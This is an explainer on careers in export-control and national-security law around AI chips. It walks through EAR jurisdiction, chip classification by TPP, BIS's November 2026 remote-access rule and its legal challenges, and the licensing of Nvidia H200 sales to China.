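# Export control and national security law careers in AI chip policy

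## The law on AI chips and the lawyers who work on it

Export control and national security lawyers help decide who may buy or rent the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. Some write and enforce the rules at the US Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments. Others advise companies, either from law firms or as in-house lawyers at businesses that design chips or rent out computing power. Policy researchers treat the subject as part of compute governance, which means steering the development of AI by controlling or monitoring access to computing hardware.

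Advocates of this career claim that one lawyer can make an unusually large difference to who obtains AI computing power. They reason that a handful of companies supply the most advanced chips, and that a small number of officials and advisers set the terms for selling them.

Most of the work involves one set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them to control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where older texts use "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term.

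### Exports, reexports and transfers

A company needs a government license only for certain movements of an item, so a lawyer first identifies the type of movement. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a chip design abroad can be an export, just as flying servers to Dubai can. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as the movement of an item already under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another.

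The third movement is the in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Exyte China, the Chinese arm of a German builder of chip factories, for example, got this wrong when it arranged for local suppliers to deliver flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts to a plant of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. SMIC was on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to which exports of specified items need a license. According to LexBlog, BIS counted 884 items worth about $2.85 million and accepted that Exyte China had not understood that deliveries between Chinese companies could need an American license, although the company knew who the end user was.

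A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a chip designer in California shares controlled files with a colleague on a work visa, the law treats the release as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule does not cover US permanent residents, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains. The equivalent release abroad is called a deemed reexport. Because both involve knowledge and code, they matter more to a company that designs chips than to one that only resells them.

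For years, the EAR did not cover remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent access to chips in a third country even when nobody could lawfully ship it those chips. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap by regulating the chips that go into such data centers and how operators use them.

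### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100, one of its best-known AI chips, in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan. US law can apply to a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia even if it never enters the United States.

One way a foreign product comes under the EAR is by containing controlled US parts worth more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. Lawyers call the allowance below that share *de minimis*.

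The foreign direct product (FDP) rules need no American part at all. A direct product is whatever someone makes immediately and directly by using a given technology or piece of software. If the technology is American and appears on the right list, the product falls under the EAR wherever the factory stands. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, written for companies new to the subject, calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". For AI chips the governing text is paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, and a lawyer applies it in this order:

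1. How did the manufacturer make the item? The test is met if the item is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. It is also met if the item comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or from a plant with one essential machine of that kind, testing equipment included.
2. What is the item? It must be an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or a closely related product.
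3. Where is it going? Until January 2025 the rule applied only if the seller knew that the item was bound for certain countries, or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS rewrote the paragraph in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of that month, and the scope is now worldwide.

BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. The chip also stays under the EAR after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

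A manufacturer would struggle to produce a competitive AI chip without meeting the first test, because leading chip factories rely on American production equipment and chip designers rely on American design software. BIS has also used FDP rules well beyond AI chips. Its table of the FDP rules (2024) lists twelve, including rules for Russia, Iran and particular groups of companies on the Entity List.

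An FDP rule establishes only that US law applies. Whether the seller needs a license is a separate inquiry.

### The questions a lawyer asks of a shipment

In its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, BIS orders that inquiry by item, destination, and then end user and end use. A license exception may remove the need for a license. Suppose a Singaporean company that runs a data center in Malaysia orders 100 servers, each holding eight H100s, from a manufacturer in Taiwan.

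#### Item

The Commerce Control List places each controlled item under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Computers and assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The suffix ".z" marks products that meet the AI chip limits but belong under another number, for instance because they include encryption.

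To classify a chip, the lawyer and an engineer work out its total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of computing power. A technical note to 3A090 gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which explains the 2, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually equals the TOPS figure (trillions of operations per second) on a manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

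The fastest version of the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia advertises 3,958 for the same chip, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. The note requires the "dense" figure, without sparsity, so the engineer has to pick the right line of the data sheet. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest counts, but 16-bit operations also give 15,832 here because the chip runs them at half the speed and they are twice as long.

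A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph, as National Law Review notes. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit. BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a performance density of about 19. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its density reaches 5.92. 3A090.b covers a band of less dense chips, and Faegre Drinker (2025) lists some of the limits for that band. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips, each below the TPP limit.

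#### Destination

For most goods, a lawyer looks up the reason for control in a chart of countries, but AI chips have their own provision, § 742.6. It requires a license for destinations in BIS's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some allied countries. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In 2023, BIS extended the controls to D:1 and D:4, which include many more countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among those added.

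Malaysia is one of five countries that BIS added in November 2026, so the order needs a license. It would not need one if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller filed monthly reports on the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also mentions a new requirement specific to the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, but BIS's summary of the rule names only the five countries.

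#### End user

If the Singaporean company had put its data center in Japan, the seller would not need a license because of the destination. It would still have to screen the buyer, the shipper and the final user against the Entity List and the list of persons to whom BIS has denied export privileges. It would also have to check the customer's ownership, because a seller needs a license to send AI chips anywhere in the world "for" an entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. A seller would therefore need a license to supply a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Tokyo. BIS and some of the lawyers who advise industry now disagree about how broadly to read "for", in particular whether it covers a Chinese company that rents most of a data center.

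#### End use

End-use controls, found in Part 744 of the EAR, are license requirements that depend on how an item will be used, whatever its destination. The military end-use control in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) covers China and several other countries. The newest control concerns data centers that give companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to chips with an aggregate (combined) TPP of more than 12 million. The 100 servers hold 800 chips with a TPP of 15,832 each, or about 12.67 million in total. If a Beijing company is to rent all of them, the seller needs a license even to export them to Japan. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives a similar figure, roughly 758.

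This requirement, like many in the EAR, depends on what the seller knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) stresses that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Investigators can infer knowledge if a company ignored warning signs, which lawyers call red flags. For example, if a data center will not tell the seller who its customers are, the seller has to resolve that red flag before shipping.

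#### License exceptions

A license exception lets a seller who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists several that the AI Diffusion Rule created for AI chips. BIS has since removed two, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, and kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers production but not final use. Most exceptions are unavailable for Malaysia, and the data center control allows none unless BIS provides otherwise.

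So the seller applies for a license through a BIS website. Officials decide under a stated review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. This policy can matter more than the license requirement itself. The seller of the 100 servers would get a case-by-case review, in which BIS weighs national security and the quality of Malaysia's own export controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China.

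### The controls since 2022

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, along with controls on the equipment for making them (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The original test combined a chip's processing power with the speed of its connections to other chips, and Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the test, added performance density, and extended the license requirement to more than 40 countries through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule. It corrected both rules in 2024. That December, it also restricted high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), wrote two more FDP rules for chipmaking equipment, and added 140 companies to the Entity List (Mondaq, *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access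 To Semiconductor Technology*).

### Three sources of authority

BIS draws most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the president control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. The Commerce Department exercises most of that authority. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted BIS from the usual requirement to give public notice before making a rule, and barred companies from using the ordinary process for challenging federal rules in court. BIS can therefore put a rule into force the day it is published and take comments afterwards, as it did in November 2026.

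Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president may block property and prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of the resulting sanctions. The EAR drew their legal authority from this act for most of the years between 2001 and 2018, because Congress had let the older export statute lapse.

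The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risk. Its legal basis is section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress last overhauled in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. The Treasury also runs the newer rules on American investment in foreign technology companies.

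### Where the lawyers sit

| Employer | Part in AI chip policy | Its lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | BIS writes the EAR, issues licenses and brings civil cases | Office of the Chief Counsel for Industry and Security, a branch of the department's general counsel |
| Treasury | Runs sanctions, chairs CFIUS, screens outbound investment | The general counsel's office, including a chief counsel for OFAC |
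| Justice | Prosecutes export crimes, sits on CFIUS | National Security Division and the US Attorneys' offices |
| State | Reviews license applications, controls arms exports | Office of the Legal Adviser |
| Defense | Reviews license applications for military risk | The general counsel's office |
| Congress | Writes the statutes and oversees the agencies | Committee counsel, chiefly on House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking |
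| Law firms | Advise companies, apply for licenses, defend investigations | Export control and national security practices |
| Chipmakers | Classify products, check customers, obtain licenses | In-house counsel, beside a trade compliance team |
| Cloud companies | Buy chips and check who rents them | In-house counsel, beside a trade compliance team |

Some influence on export controls is informal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cannot send bills to the floor, but it investigates companies and presses the agencies. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November 2026 rule the day it was released (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Morrison Foerster, by contrast, called some of BIS's statements in that rule about past data center deals "significant but contestable" and suggested that clients consider raising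 concerns with the agency.

In most of these places lawyers are a minority. At BIS, licensing officers handle applications and engineers judge what a chip can do; neither job requires a law degree. BIS's November 2026 rule lists the director of its Regulatory Policy Division as the contact for general questions and the director of its division for AI, computers and telecommunications as the contact for technical ones. The chief counsel's lawyers check that a draft rule stays within the statute, advise on hard license cases and represent BIS when it seeks a civil penalty. BIS's special agents investigate suspected violations, often with the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations, but only Justice Department prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

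Companies similarly divide the work between trade compliance staff and lawyers. Trade compliance staff classify products, check customers, obtain licenses and stop unlawful sales. Many are engineers, logistics specialists or former customs staff. Lawyers get involved when a rule is unclear, when a red flag remains unresolved or when the company has to decide whether to report a possible violation. Legal privilege is another reason to involve them, because a company can usually withhold its lawyer's advice from investigators, but not a compliance analyst's email.

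The agency that issues a rule does not always write it. BIS published the November 2026 rule and will enforce it, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

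## Writing a rule: remote access to AI chips, November 2026

The November 2026 rule had to control remote access, which BIS had long told companies it did not control. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing time does not export anything, because it does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. BIS reasoned the same way about hosted software, as Legal 500 notes. Foreigners could run a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

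The gap became important for AI chips after October 2022, when BIS restricted direct sales to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies, and some of the chips probably reached China illegally. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

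In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was "concerned" that China could use rented computing power to undermine the chip controls, and that it was still considering how to respond through regulation. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) treats that remark as an admission that the controls did not yet cover rentals. The remark is now evidence in a dispute about what the law was at the time.

### The first attempt: the AI Diffusion Rule

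BIS first tried to close the gap in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups:

- Companies in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited numbers of chips, unless they had a parent in an arms-embargoed country.
- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial.
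- Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Faegre Drinker. That equals about 49,900 H100s. A country could receive up to twice as much if it gave the US government satisfactory security commitments.

A customer in the last group could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorization to build data centers abroad, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

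The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training that determine its output. A new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computer operations, except weights that a developer had published. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) adds that BIS believed no existing model met the test but expected some to meet it soon.

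To cover remote access, the drafters wrote a presumption that certain rentals of computing power would lead to an unlicensed export of controlled model weights. This fitted BIS's old reasoning quite well, because a customer who trains a model in a foreign data center usually wants to take the weights home, and the weights then cross a border. But the presumption left a lot out, because a Chinese company that rented chips to train a smaller model, or to run one it already had, would not have been exporting controlled weights.

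Chipmakers and foreign governments objected to the country groups. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not rely on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Seven Republican senators wrote a letter saying they feared buyers would turn to cheap Chinese products, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

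BIS then left the text in the regulations for 18 months. Some of its provisions wrote earlier BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster recalls that companies were unsure whether those provisions still applied. In the meantime, a May 2025 BIS policy statement made it a red flag for a data center to train AI models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons programs (summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). In January 2026, BIS began requiring companies that wanted to sell certain chips to China to identify their customers' remote users in countries of concern, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Neither step banned ordinary commercial rentals.

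The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country groups and the control on model weights, neither of which BIS had ever enforced.

### How section 744.24 works

The new rule applies the control to the hardware. Under Section 744.24, a person needs a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if they know the chips are destined for a data center that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The rental contract itself needs no license, but the data center's operator may need one because of how BIS treats changes in the use of a chip.

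#### The threshold

The threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP equals about 758 H100s. Those chips usually come in servers of eight, so a customer crosses it with the 95th full server. Newer chips reach the limit sooner, as these estimates by National Law Review show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
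| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let a customer buy more than twice as much without a license. But the older limit counted the chips a customer received in a year, while the new one counts the computing power that the covered companies can use. A data center with 10,000 H100s stays below the new limit if its Chinese customers together have access to only 700.

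An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading those customers over several buildings. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if their only link is digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve covered customers from the rest.

#### Customers and their owners

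Whether a customer counts depends on its headquarters and its ultimate parent, but under a note to the section, the seller should also find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Holland & Knight thinks the note extends "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

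Suppose a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a startup headquartered in Singapore and chooses most of its directors. The main text might not cover the startup, because a 30 percent shareholder is not obviously a parent. The seller still has to ask about the investor, and a cautious lawyer would probably treat the startup as covered.

In the preamble, the explanation that BIS publishes ahead of the legal text, the agency also applies the control when a customer from outside the D:5 countries uses its access to train models for a D:5 company, helps train them, or supplies models to such a company. A server manufacturer may therefore have to ask what its customer's customers do with the models they build.

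#### What the seller must know

The ordinary rule on red flags requires a seller to investigate before shipping. Under the stricter new section, if a data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the seller is presumed to have "knowledge" and needs a license unless it can resolve the problem first.

The words "or is unable to" put the seller in the same position whether a data center refuses to name its customers or cannot name them because of a confidentiality promise or local privacy law. Sellers now have good reason to make disclosure a condition of sale, and their lawyers have to write that condition into contracts under many different legal systems.

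A seller who ships without a license must also warn the buyer that later changing how the chips are used may require BIS's permission, according to National Law Review.

#### Chips already in place

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. A data center in Japan that bought its chips for Japanese customers would therefore need a license before it gave a Beijing company access to 800 H100s. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. It cannot rely on the *de minimis* allowance if the chips are inside a foreign-made server, and being American does not exempt it.

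The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and none of these happens to a chip that stays in Virginia. The same Beijing company could rent the same 800 chips there without triggering this control.

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies when the rule took effect must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if they wish to continue, or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. The rule also does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that an operator cannot tell what will happen if it applies on time but BIS does not issue a license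 before the deadline.

#### Recommender systems

Section 744.24 requires no license if the computing power is used only for a "commercial recommender system" and the seller files a report with BIS, as WilmerHale explains. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank, filter or suggest products and content. The exception covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and it excludes any system that generates new content.

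A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Thailand to rank its products. It would lose the exception if the same system also wrote the product descriptions. The exporter would have trouble noticing the change from outside, since both jobs run on the same chips.

### A new reading of an older rule

In the preamble, BIS also interprets the older license requirement in § 744.23(a)(3), which applies when a seller sends AI chips "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS states that this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that such an entity receives. On BIS's reading, it also covers shipments made on the entity's behalf, for instance where the entity paid for the chips or had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, a company's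 report of its own possible violation, usually made in the hope of a lower penalty.

Under this reading, § 744.23 covers some deals that § 744.24 does not. If a Beijing company rents all 400 H100s in a small Japanese data center, the total is about 6.3 million TPP, well under the new threshold. The seller would still need a license under § 744.23, because the Beijing company is the only remote user. If the company instead rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large data center, only § 744.24 applies.

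BIS's account of the past is hard to reconcile with what it wrote at the time. It added the phrase "for an entity" in October 2023, the same month it described rented computing power as a problem it was still considering. Its May 2025 policy statement treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use rather than as a violation in itself. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access.

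BIS could reply that its 2023 remark was about rentals in general, while its reading covers only shipments where the seller knew who the main user would be. The phrase can be read that way, but a company had little reason to do so before November 2026, which would help the company if BIS sought a penalty.

For now, lawyers for the companies that supplied such data centers have to answer the question. A disclosure may reduce the penalty, but it also gives BIS an account of conduct that the client may have good grounds to call lawful.

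### Five countries, the Emirates and chip factories

Other parts of the rule deal with chips that leave a permitted country illegally and with chips that Chinese companies design themselves.

BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries subject to the license requirement because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The total is now about 45, according to The Legal 500, and BIS can add more. Commerce also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, The Vanguard USA reports. Sellers with chips already on the way had 30 days to complete those deliveries under the old rules.

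The United Arab Emirates received better terms. Most AI chip shipments there need a license, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. The seller needs no license if BIS has approved the recipient and every end user in advance and put them on a published list. Holland & Knight describes the Emirati requirement as new, while The Legal 500 describes it as preserving favorable treatment that BIS granted in July 2026. The data center control still applies, so an approved Emirati company cannot freely rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

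The changes for chip factories build on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a factory to presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph, unless it can show otherwise. The 2026 rule removes some of the ways to rebut this presumption if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country subject to the license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or in one of the five added countries. It also requires factories and packaging companies to get a license before they send 3A090.a chips anywhere, unless BIS's rules class the designer as "approved" or "authorized".

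Only designers from Taiwan and certain groups of mostly allied countries can be "authorized". Holland & Knight points out that Israel is not in those groups, so an Israeli chip designer without "approved" status faces immediate disruption. The rule was aimed at Chinese access to chips, but it affects Israeli designers because the drafters relied on country groups that BIS had drawn up for other purposes.

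### Does the statute reach a computing service?

ECRA gives the government power over the movement of items, defined as commodities, software and technology. It also covers some activities of Americans, such as support for foreign weapons programs. It has no separate provision on computing services that foreign companies sell. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for any part of the rule that regulates the service itself rather than the export of chips.

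BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The wording of § 744.24 partly supports that description, more in some situations than in others.

BIS has strong legal authority to require a license when a manufacturer ships new servers to a data center and knows that a Beijing company will use them. The act plainly covers the export of the servers, and BIS has long based license requirements on what a buyer will do with an item.

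The law is less clear when the servers are already in place and the operator takes on a Beijing company as a new customer. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user, so BIS can argue that taking on the customer is such a change. The operator can answer that it is still the end user and still uses the chips to run a data center. It can also cite BIS's 2009 opinion that a customer who rents computing capacity receives no item.

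BIS's case is weakest against an operator that keeps an existing customer after the 90 days end. No chip has moved, and neither the customer nor the use has changed. It is difficult to see what has been exported, reexported or transferred, which may be why the rule does not identify which prohibition applies.

BIS may not need to win that argument, because it controls the next shipment of chips and the rule lets it notify individual companies that specified items need a license. A data center operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong commercial reason to apply for a license, even if a court would have excused it from needing one.

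The doubts about authority had already come up in Congress. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to cloud access. He told colleagues that the existing "physical export controls" did not cover such access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

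BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, and WilmerHale treats this as evidence that BIS lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency may ask for explicit authority simply to avoid a lawsuit. Explicit authority over remote access would settle most of the argument about installed chips. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

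Global News reported in November that senators were also considering proposals to have Commerce track AI chips after export. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would do this by requiring exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location checks could help BIS find smuggled chips, but they would not reveal who was renting a chip that had stayed in its authorized location.

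### What a court could hear

ECRA bars companies from challenging the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets a court strike down a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited ECRA when it skipped notice and comment for this rule.

A company could still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or entirely outside its legal powers. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted that courts could hear such claims, along with constitutional ones, despite a similar exemption in an older export statute. But *ultra vires* claims are very hard to win. The Supreme Court held in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that the agency must have violated a specific prohibition in a statute. ECRA doesn't mention computing services,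 which may leave BIS without clear permission to regulate them but doesn't prohibit it from doing so.

The strongest challenge to BIS's new reading of § 744.23 is probably constitutional. Due process requires the government to give fair warning of what the law forbids, and BIS's earlier statements suggested that rentals were lawful. But a foreign operator with no presence in the United States might not be able to rely on the Constitution.

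The remaining option is to wait for BIS or the Justice Department to bring a case and then argue in defense that the rule goes beyond the statute. Few general counsel would recommend this, because the company would risk a heavy penalty, and possibly its access to American chips, to test a legal theory. A company that depends on BIS for licenses also has reason to avoid suing the agency.

Lawyers have therefore focused much of their advice on the comment period, which BIS set to close on January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. The Legal 500 recommends asking how BIS will decide license applications from data centers, because "case-by-case" review leaves it largely unclear which ones it will approve. BIS has no legal duty to answer comments, since ECRA exempts it from the usual procedures.

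### Who held the pen

BIS's policy staff and the chief counsel's lawyers normally write the first draft of a chip rule. ECRA directs Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and the White House office that reviews regulations sends important drafts to other agencies for comment. If officials cannot agree, the dispute goes to more senior officials, often through the National Security Council. Other departments influence most major BIS rules, but BIS writes the final text.

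This time BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for the agency to distance itself publicly from its own rule and saw a possible breakdown in coordination between agencies. His comments appear in UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*, which relays a report by the *South China Morning Post*.

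Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were then openly disagreeing about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that the US government suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump acknowledged the tension on the day BIS released the rule. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued that this scandal prompted the rule, VOA reports. The timing fits his account, but BIS had acknowledged the gap three years earlier and the House had already voted to close it.

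BIS issued the rule in Kessler's name. That probably removes any objection to its unusual authorship, because ECRA gives the power to Commerce and a Commerce official exercised it.

Senior officials decided whether and when to issue the rule. The drafters determined much of what it does through their wording, such as the presumption against a data center that cannot name its customers and the double "exclusively" in the recommender exception. BIS's announcement does not name the drafters, so there is no way to tell whether a lawyer made each of these choices or a policy official made it and a lawyer checked it.

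To apply the text, BIS staff must now decide what "significant" means for existing data centers, which applications to approve, and what to do about those still pending on February 17.

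## Licensing exports: Nvidia's H200 and China

When a chip export requires a license, officials decide whether a particular seller may send a certain number of chips to a particular buyer, and on what terms. In 2026 the most contested of these decisions concerned Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in processing power but has more and faster memory.

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips of that class. Kessler defended the change in a bureau press release, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". After Trump's decision, lawyers still had to work out which buyers could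 get the chips, under what conditions, and how the government could lawfully collect the fee.

### Which chips qualified

Under the January rule, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the chip's working memory, and bandwidth measures how fast data moves between that memory and the processor. A chip running a large language model has to read much of the model from memory for each fragment of text it produces, so bandwidth often limits its speed more than processing power does.

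The table combines the TPP figures from the previous section with the bandwidths on the manufacturers' data sheets:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, and fails both tests by a wide margin. The MI325X is only 81 below the TPP limit. BIS probably started with the two chips in Trump's announcement and set the limits just above their specifications.

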